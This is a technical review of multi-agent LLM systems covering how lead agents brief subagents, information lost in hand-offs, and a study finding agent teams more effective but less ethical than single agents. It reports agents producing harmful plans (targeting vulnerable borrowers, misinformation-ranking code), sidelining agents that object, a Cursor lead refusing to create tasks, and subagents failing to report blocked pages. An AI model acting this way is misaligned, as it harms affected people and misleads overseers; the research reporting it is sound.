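P(i) is the probability of choosing model i before the edit, and Q(i) is the probability afterwards. If the edit changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and D is 0. Suppose a router picks between two models with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and an edit changes both to 0.5. Then D = 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. Swapping P and Q gives 0.22, so anyone reporting D should state which distribution came first. D is infinite if, after the edit, the router never picks a model it sometimes picked before. This can easily happen by chance when someone estimates the probabilities from a few runs of a lead agent.

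Ghosh and colleagues removed or masked the numbers in a task, shuffled its sentences, or deleted phrases that called for reasoning. Early in training, the router reacted strongly to these edits. Later, its reactions depended on the type of task. Changing the numbers shifted its choices most on school mathematics problems, while shuffling sentences and deleting reasoning phrases had more effect on general knowledge and coding tasks. In some cases, the router became more confident after critical information was removed.

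The edits changed the user's task, not a lead's instructions, and the router doesn't write briefs. The router also reads the first 30 tokens of each model's answer, so some of the shift probably came from the ten models reacting to the damaged task. The measure does carry over to LLM leads, since anyone can count which subagents a lead calls before and after an edit.

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) damaged the prompts of a randomly chosen 20% of the agents in a system, with at least one agent affected in every run. They deleted 60% of the words in those prompts, replaced 60% with random characters, or shuffled the word order. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. In MetaGPT, agents with fixed roles such as product manager, architect and engineer pass work along. Its score on a software development test fell from 70.5% to 21.6%. AgentVerse, which recruits its agents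 to suit the task, fell from 66.5% to 44.6%.

A single agent's score fell from 66.0% to 25.0%, though its only prompt was always the damaged one. For MetaGPT, damaging part of the team was therefore about as harmful as damaging a single agent working alone. Later agents in a chain depend on earlier ones, so a corrupted role near the start can spoil everything after it. However, Lee and colleagues did not report separate results for damaged leads, and they measured task success and whether the system detected the damaged agents. Their results show how fragile some teams are when a prompt turns partly into gibberish, which is a much larger change than a developer editing a sentence.

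### What developers report

Developers have seen the effects of ordinary prompt edits, but not in controlled tests. Anthropic's early Research agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic calls prompt engineering its main way of improving such behaviour. To stop the agents from doing too much work on simple queries, it added the rules described earlier, which tie the number of agents to the difficulty of the question. The rules also suggest 3–10 tool calls for simple fact-finding and 10–15 for each subagent in a direct comparison, and they call for clearly divided responsibilities in complex research. A comparison with two to four subagents could take 20 to 60 calls, so the lead controls the total effort partly through the number of subagents and the instructions it gives them. Anthropic says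 the rules help the lead allocate resources efficiently, but does not compare the number of subagents before and after the change.

Anthropic's post also gives the example of a prompt tweak that might raise success rates from 30% to 80%. Anthropic uses it to illustrate the large gains available early in an agent's development and to explain why about 20 test questions are enough at that stage. It doesn't say that it measured this gain, or that the tweak was to a lead's prompt. With 20 questions, a rise from 6 correct answers to 16 is hard to miss, but a rise from 6 to 9 could easily be luck, because the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points. Twenty questions are therefore too few to detect most of the likely effects of small edits to a mature system.

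In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how hundreds of agents at the coding company Cursor spent close to a week building a web browser in 2026. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty of them did about as much work as two or three, and they avoided the difficult tasks. Cursor then assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out the plans, with a judge to decide after each cycle whether to continue.

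Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the later versions of the design in detail. In the final one, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It creates tasks and starts a subplanner for any part of the project that is large enough. Subplanners can start subplanners of their own. Each worker carries out one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and sends back a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the task. The planner reads the reports and can keep planning in response.

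Lin found that small differences in wording had large effects. Agents produced few tasks when asked to generate "many tasks", but became far more ambitious when asked for 20–100. Lin also found that prohibitions worked better than reminders. For example, telling agents not to leave partial implementations was more effective than telling them to remember to finish. Vague instructions about implementing web standards led agents to spend time on obscure, rarely used features. Agents told to build the browser from scratch still used outside code libraries until the instructions for a later run listed the ones they must not use.

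Lin concluded from this experience that the harness and the models matter but the prompts matter more. The same two posts contain much evidence against such a simple ranking. The equal-status agents still did not use the shared file properly after more prompting, and Cursor had to change the structure. One later version gave a single lead the jobs of planning, delegating, reviewing, merging and several others. That lead sometimes stopped running agents, did the work itself or refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. Lin blames the number of roles, and Cursor again divided them among several agents. Lin also found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex. Cursor changed prompts, models and code over the same period and published no comparison that varied only one of them, so its experience cannot show which matters most.

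### When one edit calls for another

Revising prompts by hand is slow, and several groups have automated it. *Experience as a Compass* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from Wikipedia and changes both what the lead reads and the other agents' prompts. The lead ran on Qwen3-14B or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The agents under it ran on GPT-4o-mini and had roles such as splitting up the question, retrieving passages and checking evidence. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was trained further.

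For each training question, the lead proposes several teams and orders of work, and the system tries them all. It ranks the attempts by answer quality and then by tokens used. The lead writes down in ordinary language why some attempts did better, and the system stores these lessons with a record of how often each has helped. When a similar question comes up, the system adds the relevant lessons to the lead's context, so in effect it keeps editing the lead's prompt.

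The system revises the other agents' prompts separately. When an attempt fails, the lead names the agent most responsible. The system collects that agent's recent failures, writes several variants of its prompt and runs the whole team again with each variant. It draws short-term corrections and more general principles from the comparison, adds them to the prompt and removes instructions that are redundant or of little use. If a team keeps failing, the system replaces the agent or adds another.

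Li and Ramakrishnan then switched off each part in turn. Without the lead's stored lessons, accuracy typically fell by a relative 6–15%. Without revisions to the other agents' prompts, it fell by up to 30% on one set of multi-step questions. In this system, editing the subagents sometimes mattered more than editing what the lead reads. But the comparison measured only final answers, and the lead's choice of which agent to blame also guided the edits to the subagents. The two parts together improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate contributions, which suggests that the value of an edit to one agent depends on the prompts of the others.

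Suppose the prompts for a lead agent and its subagents all call for short summaries, and the system scores 70. If a developer edits only the lead's prompt, to make the lead compare sources in detail, the subagents still leave out the details and the score falls to 62. If the developer edits only the subagents' prompts, to make them report every source, the lead has to read far more than it uses and the score falls to 65. Making both edits raises the score to 80, but a developer who tested them one at a time would reject both.

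Trying every combination of prompts quickly becomes impractical, since ten candidates for each of five agents give 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. *MAPRO* (2025), a method for searching them, notes that changing one prompt can affect many agents downstream, so methods that improve each prompt locally are prone to fail. As a compromise, *MASPO* (2026) revises each agent's prompt a little before moving on to the next, and repeats the cycle several times. Perfecting the first agent's prompt before touching the others would fit it to the way the later agents behaved before their own prompts improved.

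Some couplings are less visible, because prompts also help connect the parts of the system. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) warns that automatic methods edit prompts as plain text on the assumption that this is safe, and that this assumption can fail in multi-agent systems. For example, an edit that makes a lead's prompt clearer might remove the format that the software uses to find the lead's instructions to subagents. The subagents would then receive no usable instructions.

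The tests for a subagent can also go out of date when the lead changes. *Build, Judge, Optimize* (2026), which describes a shopping assistant, tunes each subagent on examples from recorded runs and scores its replies against a short checklist. Because the lead gives each subagent a limited, structured context, the developers can test one reply without running the whole system. But the recorded contexts came from the lead as it was then, so after an edit to the lead, a subagent could pass all its old tests and still do badly on the briefs it now receives. The same paper also tries tuning the whole team together, which avoids this problem but requires many more complete runs.

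## What is lost or added when the lead agent writes a subagent's instructions

Early in developing its Research system, Anthropic let the lead agent write very short briefs, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic attributes this to the vague brief, which fitted either topic. The subagents could not have removed the overlap, because only the lead agent had access to all their instructions.

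Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has a similar checklist that adds the subagent's permitted actions, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It also warns against ever delegating "fix everything". In a sufficient brief on the chip shortage, the lead agent might ask one subagent which chips carmakers ran short of in 2021 and why. It might also limit the sources to company filings and the trade press, explain that another subagent is covering 2025, and ask for a dated list with a source for each entry.

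The lead has to work out what the subagent doesn't know, because a checklist can't specify which facts to include. Models often get this wrong. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 models write prompts for subagents. The models left out background that a role needed and sent material to roles it was not meant for. In one scenario with two similar hand-off instructions, the models sent one to the wrong role in 23.7% of cases and the other in 26.6%. Some prompts put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where the subagent would find it only after opening the file. Omissions are hard to spot, because a brief that lacks a vital fact, or an ethical constraint on the whole task, can still look complete.

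### A test of delegated search

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how delegation affects accuracy on tasks that are easy to divide. Each prompt asked for several facts: the publication years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, the economic growth rates of four countries, or the launch years of four products. No fact depended on another, so the lead agent could give each one to a different subagent. Some prompts asked about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff (the date their training data end), and others about facts from after it.

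The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all from 2025. Each ran in four set-ups: without tools, as a single agent with web search, as a lead that had to delegate finding every fact, and as a lead that could answer from memory when it knew the answer. The leads could not search. Their subagents ran on the same model, started with a fresh context and returned only a final answer. The table gives the average share of facts each set-up got right.

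| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Lead that may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Lead that must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did about as well as a single agent on older facts but 9 percentage points worse on newer ones. Across all 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, it scored below the single agent in 21 and above it in 10. Letting the lead choose whether to delegate did not help. Leads with a choice answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave the wrong year from memory for the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie*, but found the correct year when it had to delegate.

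The effect of forced delegation varied widely between models. On growth rates for 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent and 0.35 with forced delegation. This is one of 16 combinations of model and dataset for newer facts, but it accounts for more than a third of the average gap between single agents and forced delegation. Qwen3-30B, the weakest single agent, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions. The samples of newer facts were also small, with 12 prompts about Nobel laureates and 20 about books. The 30 prompts about products all drew on the same 20 products, so one hard product could lower the score several times.

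Two details of the design may have put delegation at a disadvantage, apart from anything lost in the briefs. A single agent with five books could run ten searches and use most of them on the hardest book, whereas a subagent could run only two before it had to answer, although the lead could then send out another subagent. Also, the subagents' prompt told them to use their tools judiciously and not to search if they knew the answer, while the single agent's prompt just told it to search if it did not know.

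### False context in the brief

Stojanovska and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare the briefs with the original questions and found that leads often added details the user had not given. In up to 98% of its briefs on books from before the cutoff, GPT-5 stated what kind of work the title was, and with forced delegation it was right 93% of the time. For books from 2026, it was right only 6% of the time.

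One prompt asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the lead agent, told its subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song but not for the novel. In another case, GPT-5 described Kathryn Stockett's novel *The Calamity Club* to its subagent as a film or short film. The right book appeared in the subagent's search results three times, but the subagent kept looking for a film and eventually guessed 1913, which GPT-5 put in its final answer.

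Single agents make such assumptions too. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for newer books itself and added a kind of work, such as "film", to the query, it was always wrong about the kind. But a single agent that searches for a film and finds a novel can correct itself, because it has the user's question in its context. A subagent has only the brief, where the lead's guess looks like part of the task.

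A rule against adding anything to the subagent's instructions would also remove useful details. One lead helped its subagent find the right book by naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*. The lead's system prompt may encourage guesses, because it tells the lead to make each subproblem self-contained, and naming the kind of work is an obvious way to do that. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test the prompt without that sentence. Removing it would directly test how a small edit to the lead's prompt changes what subagents search for.

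### What the lead doesn't learn from the answer

Subagents also sometimes leave out information when they report back to the lead. In one run, a lead told its subagent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocks some automated visitors. The subagent could not open the page and did not tell the lead, so the lead sent further requests that failed for the same reason.

Websites refused 13% of page visits by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. On the facts affected by refusals, single agents got about 73% right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. These gaps of about 20 points are much larger than the overall gaps, which fits the idea that a lead can't work around an obstacle its subagents don't report. But Stojanovska and colleagues did not count how often subagents failed to report a failed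 visit. The facts affected by refusals may also have been harder in one set-up than in another.

In rare cases, the lead rejects a subagent's correct answer. In one, a subagent reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the lead, gpt-oss-120b, concluded that the subagent was wrong and the year was 2022. Leads questioned or rejected about 3% of all answers but only 0.2–0.3% of the correct ones, so openly doubting correct answers can't explain much of the lost accuracy.

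Leads more often gave a subagent the same task again without comment, after 6.6% of answers about older facts and 8.6% of answers about newer ones. The rates for correct answers were almost the same, at 6.4% and 8.8%, so the decision to ask again had little to do with whether the first answer was right. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks on the older growth rates. A lead that sees only a year or a percentage has little basis for deciding which answers to check.

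Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of the problems by editing prompts. They told subagents to report pages they could not open, and tested this on 2025 growth rates. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44 with forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 with optional delegation, still far below the single agent's 0.89. In the same two settings, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62. With 30 prompts, each original score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so all four changes could be due to chance.

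The other edit was an instruction not to repeat a search in slightly different words. Agents had done this in 7% of consecutive searches as single agents and 11% under delegation. On the books questions, the share of repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen3-30B and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Neither edit addressed the false context in the briefs.

### A field name that never reached the coding subagent

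A wrong result doesn't show where the necessary information was lost. In *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark in which a model must build a working AI agent for a business, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found a way to locate the loss for one kind of detail. In their own set-up, a lead agent interviews a simulated customer and delegates the programming to a coding subagent. The subagent sees only what the lead writes in two text fields, "task" and "context". Each call starts a new conversation, but files from earlier calls remain.

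In three of the seven tasks, the finished agent receives documents as attachments, with the contents in a field called `file_data`. The lead's system prompt gives this name. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 had to build an agent that checks contracts against a company's policies. The lead told the coding subagent that the input might include files, and that the document text was whatever the input contained. The subagent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`. The finished agent therefore never read the contracts and scored 0.37. In another run of the task, the lead told the subagent to decode the "file data", and the result scored 0.50.

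Srivastava and colleagues searched the records of 292 runs by seven models for such mistakes and classified each by where the name was lost.

| Cause | What the records show | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | The lead had the name, but none of its messages to the subagent contained it | 29 |
| Elicitation gap | The lead never obtained the name | 19 |
| Implementation error | The subagent received the name and still got it wrong | 6 |

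All 29 hand-off losses concerned `file_data`. The other 25 failures concerned the field names the finished agent had to use in its answers, which the lead could learn only by asking the customer. Better briefs could therefore have prevented at most 29 of these 54 failures. The lead needed to ask more questions to avoid the 19 elicitation gaps. A breakdown by model also lists two runs in which the subagent received `file_data` but never used it, and the total of 54 appears to exclude these runs.

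The 29 losses occurred in 9.9% of all runs, but a loss was possible only in the 126 runs with attachments, and 23% of those had one. Of the 29, 24 came from the contract-checking task, whose description had no section on input format. The description of a task about customer calls, by contrast, repeated that the agent must decode `file_data`. The lead may be more likely to include a detail in the brief if the task description repeats it.

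The rate also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each kept the name in all 18 runs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six, Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven and gpt-oss-120b in eight. All seven leads received the same general advice to give clear descriptions and include relevant context, but were not told to copy the interface word for word.

These counts are a minimum. If the lead passed the name on only after the subagent had written the code, the audit counted an implementation error rather than a hand-off loss. It also could not detect the loss of a business rule or a customer's preference, since these have no fixed wording to search for. On the contract task, runs with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44, but the weaker models lost the name more often, and their weakness probably explains part of the difference.

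Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also did the same tasks in their makers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where one agent both reads the file describing the interface and writes the code. None of them failed to read an attachment there, but the single-agent arrangement did not always score higher. When Opus 5's instructions included a stage of testing and improvement, it scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% with a separate coding subagent. Without that stage, it scored 51.7% in Claude Code and 55.7% with the subagent.

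Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding subagent the interface description as a file, so the lead could not lose the field name by paraphrasing it. This works for details that someone can write down before the run starts, but the lead still has to pass on what it learns during the run.

### Why the lead doesn't pass everything on

*AOrchestra* (2026) found that its system scored higher on 50 questions from GAIA when the lead selected and condensed the relevant parts of its context for subagents than when it gave them only a task instruction or its whole context. Subagents with only an instruction lacked clues from earlier steps. Sharing the whole context could avoid most omissions, but it left subagents to deal with a lot of irrelevant material. Fifty questions are too few to settle how large the difference is, but the result supports keeping contexts separate and improving what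 passes between them.

Separate contexts also keep the lead from having to read material that, as Ding and colleagues point out, could make its decisions worse. In the book questions, web pages about one novel don't help date the next, but a single agent keeps them all in its context and has to process them again at each later step.

Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that subagents with their own prompts and contexts investigate more independently. An agent that has followed one line of inquiry for an hour tends to continue with it, whereas a fresh one may start somewhere else. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends an ordinary subagent for independent judgement, and a fork, which inherits the lead's conversation, for continuing the same line of reasoning. An assumption in the brief can undo this independence. The subagent that looked for a film called *The Calamity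 Club* had a fresh context but still kept to the lead's mistaken assumption despite three pieces of evidence against it.

### Letting subagents ask for what they lack

Even a careful lead can't foresee everything a subagent will need. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, let the subagent pause at any point and message the lead. The message describes the subagent's progress, requests a change and quotes the tool outputs that support the request. The lead can then revise the task, supply more context, add tools or allow more steps. The same subagent continues with its history intact, so it doesn't have to repeat work.

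In one reported case, information was clearly lost in the hand-off. A user wanted to save every loft apartment in the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The lead already had the rates for 18 of the 30 postal codes and delegated the other 12. In its brief, it mentioned that it had looked up many rates but did not include them. The subagent found that the lowest of its 12 rates was 12.17, but it could not tell whether this was the lowest overall, so it paused and asked for the missing figures. The lead sent all 30, one of which was 3.44, and the subagent saved the right apartment. Without the request, it might have saved lofts in the wrong area.

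Feng and colleagues compared their system with two kinds of single agent and five earlier multi-agent systems. They tested them on GAIA, GAIA2 (in which new messages arrive while an agent works with simulated email, calendar and other apps) and 100 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The lead agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with each subagent model, which the single agents also ran on.

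| Test | Subagent model | Best single agent | Best earlier multi-agent system | Subagents that can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3 Flash | 75.2 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| GAIA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.7 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| GAIA2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.6 | 39.8 | 47.7 |
| GAIA2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 46.9 | 43.8 | 53.9 |
| GAIA2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5 | 43.8 | 55.5 |
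| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 |

The new system came first in every row, and on average it solved 9.1% more tasks than the best competitor. Most of this gain comes from GAIA2, where it led by 7 to 11 percentage points. That makes sense, because a brief for a changing situation can go out of date while the subagent is working. On SWE-bench Verified it led by only one problem out of 100 in each case, which is too small a difference to be evidence of a benefit.

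Feng and colleagues also calculated how long a subagent has to wait if the lead can intervene only when it finishes. Suppose the subagent works for H steps and a problem arises at a random moment. The average wait is then H/2 steps, and the probability that the lead responds within δ steps is

P = δ/H, for δ up to H

With their default limit of 30 steps, the average wait for help would be 15 steps, and the chance of getting it within three steps would be 10%. These figures assume that the subagent uses all its steps, but a real one might give up early. In an experiment on GAIA2, Feng and colleagues took tools away from subagents at random moments. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Interrupting subagents at fixed intervals also helped them recover, and shorter intervals helped more, but this approach cost more. On ordinary GAIA2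 tasks, frequent interruptions lowered overall success because they broke up the subagents' work.

Subagents benefit from the lead's replies as well as from the chance to ask. Success on GAIA2 fell by 7.8 points when Feng and colleagues stopped the lead from adding context in its replies, and by 10.2 points when they stopped it from revising the task. Even with these requests, a GAIA2 task with DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents cost about $0.10, compared with $0.17 for *AOrchestra*, because the subagents wasted less effort.

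Asking works only if the subagent notices that something is missing. In the crime-rate case, the subagent could notice because the brief mentioned figures that it did not contain. The coding subagent could have asked for the name of the attachment field, but it guessed. The brief about the Lord Huron song contained a complete, answerable question, so the subagent had no reason to ask. Asking therefore helps more with gaps in a brief than with false context.

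The lead's reply to a subagent can also add false context. In another of Feng and colleagues' cases, a subagent asked for clues to the official website behind an article, and the lead suggested academic-writing.org without checking it. The subagent searched that site, which sold essays written by people, and the run timed out without an answer. Their system runs only one subagent at a time. With several at once, as in Anthropic's Research system, a change to one subagent's task might require changes to the others' instructions.

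Feng and colleagues used the requests to train a small lead, Qwen3.5-9B, to write better briefs. After each request, a model judges whether it revealed a mistake that the lead could have avoided using the information it had at the time. If so, the model writes a hint, such as a reminder to include the crime rates already collected. Training then moves the lead's decisions closer to those it would make with the hint in its context. The trained lead solved 77.9% of GAIA tasks and 49.2% of GAIA2 tasks. A version trained only on its successful runs, without the hints, solved 76.1% and 46.1%. The GAIA2 difference is about four tasks out of 128.

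## How dividing a task can remove constraints that no one told the agents to drop

Some requirements apply only to the finished product. If a news site wants at most 5% of its 50 recommended articles to be misinformation, a subagent can't check this from the code that loads the articles or predicts their views. A lead agent can brief every subagent accurately about its own part and still leave none of them responsible for the limit. Unlike hand-off loss, this can happen even when the limit is in a file that every subagent can open.

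The main evidence comes from a study by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, from the Anthropic Fellows and MATS research programmes. They compared single agents with "AI organizations", teams of agents with different roles and a shared goal. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 model that Anthropic trained to follow its published principles, Claude's constitution. The researchers used the single agent's behaviour as the standard and counted a team's departures from it as misalignment.

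### Twelve tasks with conflicting goals

In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy answers a client's request for a proposal. Shen and colleagues modelled each request on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In the loan task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers often include lower-income households and certain minority communities, who tend to extend their loans or pay late fees. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending.

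The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion between them before writing, so the roles alone are less likely to explain a difference between its proposals and the consultancy's. Seven LLM judges scored the proposals from 1 to 7. For business value, they considered whether a proposal addressed the client's actual problem, how specific and original its ideas were, and how quickly it would make money. For ethics, they used eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, including discrimination, cruelty and privacy.

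The other two tasks went to a software team in which a lead agent, the project manager, divided the work among coding agents. The coders shared a codebase and needed another coder's approval for each piece of work. This approval process was their only way of communicating. For comparison, a single coder built the whole system and could take more steps.

In one software task, the software had to recommend news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. In the other, it had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In each task, no solution could meet both goals. Shen and colleagues didn't need judges for these tasks because they ran the finished software on new data and measured views and misinformation in the first, and costs and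 missed cases in the second.

### The gap with Claude Opus 4.1

On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics in both settings. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. The differences were smaller in the software tasks. Teams scored 0.09 higher on business and 0.14 lower on ethics in the news task, and 0.16 higher on business and 0.15 lower on ethics in the sepsis task.

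In the loan task, for example, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to Shen, Zhu and colleagues' blog summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed to find customers in low-income postal areas, offer them automatic refinancing after 18 months and keep records that would help defend the plan to regulators.

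Single agents refused consultancy requests more often than teams did, and refusals averaged 6.86 out of 7 on ethics. But single agents also averaged 5.75 when they complied. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, single agents' lead over teams fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so refusals account for about 22% of it. The remaining gap may still be somewhat too large, because single agents may have mostly refused the worst requests and written proposals for milder ones.

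Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Shen and colleagues recruited crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The LLM judges had scored the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a slightly larger gap. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

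### How a limit on misinformation became a reward for it

Shen and colleagues propose two main causes. The first is that dividing a task leaves agents with narrow subtasks that omit the overall constraint. Their example comes from the news task, which asked for at least 5 million views and less than 5% misinformation in the top 50 articles. A single agent ranked the articles with this formula:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

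The agent's list missed both targets, with 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views, but the agent's formula did penalise misinformation. Under that formula, an article with the maximum risk of 1 keeps only 30% of its engagement score.

In one of the team's runs, an agent wrote documentation saying that the system should minimise the spread of misinformation. A different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles:

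priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The code listed the articles with the highest priority first. With a confidence of 0.9, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.9, while one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.34. As a result, 88% of the list was misinformation, and the list attracted 4.1 million views. The documentation had also raised the limit on misinformation from 5% to 20%.

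This looks more like a mistake than a decision to sacrifice accuracy for views, because the formula doesn't include views. The list got more views only because Shen and colleagues had assigned higher view counts to misinformation. The same ranking would make sense in a tool that shows human moderators the most suspicious articles first, and the coder may have misunderstood the purpose of its part.

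Neither coder had the job of checking whether the finished system worked as documented. This problem is more basic than the one Shen and colleagues describe, which is that neither agent could see the other's work. The coders shared a codebase, so either could have opened the other's file.

Approval by another coder did not reliably catch such mistakes. In another run, the coder writing the evaluation script had no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. It asked the coder in charge of the ranking engine for approval. That coder had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

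### How a team loses its objections

The second proposed cause is that agents that raise concerns lose their influence on the result. In the consultancy, some agents considered the whole request and objected to it on ethical grounds, while others worked on financial projections or web searches. Agents that ignored the ethical questions often ignored emails from the agents that raised them, or left those agents out of later conversations. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it, so the communications director heard mainly from agents willing to continue.

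Dividing a task among agents can make refusals much rarer without making any one agent more willing to do harm. Suppose a single agent refuses a request in 60% of runs. If ten such agents decided independently and the work stopped only when all ten refused, the team would refuse in 0.6% of runs (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Real agents read the same request and influence one another, so the drop would probably be smaller.

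Agents that stayed involved often softened a plan instead of blocking it. In the loan task, some responded to ethical problems by suggesting ways to protect the bank from liability, such as a score for how complete its compliance records were. Shen and colleagues think training is partly responsible, since agents trained to be helpful tend to accommodate one another. The final proposal could then contain both the harmful strategy and the caveats.

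### What changed with Claude Opus 4.5

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. To test whether the gap between teams and single agents had changed, they fitted a regression of this form:

score = α + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × (team × newer) + error

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. α is the expected score of a single Opus 4.1 agent. β₁ is the effect of using a team with Opus 4.1, and β₂ is the effect of the newer model on a single agent. β₃ is the coefficient on the interaction term, which is 1 only for teams of Opus 4.5 agents. It measures how much more, or less, the newer model helps teams than single agents. The gap between teams and single agents is therefore β₁ with Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ with Opus 4.5.

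| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Interaction (β₃) | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | not significantly different from 0 | about the same as with Opus 4.1 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap almost disappeared, and so did most of the teams' advantage on business goals. In the news task, the single agent's ethics score rose by 0.213 and the team's rose by a similar amount, so the team still scored lower than a single agent running on the same model. If the interaction really was zero there, a team of Opus 4.5 agents would score about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

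Shen and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 had extra safety training for agents, since Anthropic had tested its safety in tasks involving email. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two models differ in other ways too. The averages also don't show that a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores in tasks about a car factory and an election.

### How well the two causes hold up

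Shen and colleagues identified both causes by reading transcripts. They did not test the first directly by adding the overall limit to the subtasks while keeping the team the same. The software scores also have another possible explanation. In the sepsis task, single Opus 4.5 agents mostly wrote a prompt without examples, which tended to result in treating every patient. Teams more often included examples, which made it possible to treat patients selectively. Treating everyone is expensive but misses no cases, so it earns a perfect ethics score. A team's lower score may partly reflect a more elaborate design rather than agents forgetting their concern for patients.

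Shen and colleagues generated 90 random consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, varying their hierarchy, roles and connections. These features had little effect on ethics. The share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics mattered most. One might expect team organisation to matter a great deal if narrow subtasks were the whole explanation. But the study did not compare different ways for a lead to divide the same task, so it provides little evidence about decomposition itself.

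Software teams of different sizes provide a somewhat better test. With Opus 4.1, teams of two, four and eight agents all had ethics scores of about 0.75–0.85, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent. Most of the drop seems to come from splitting the work at all, which fits the idea that splitting it once is enough to leave no agent responsible for the whole task.

Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, had no comparable ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Neither OpenAI model is a good test of the explanation. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, which left little room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format, so their teams could hardly work together.

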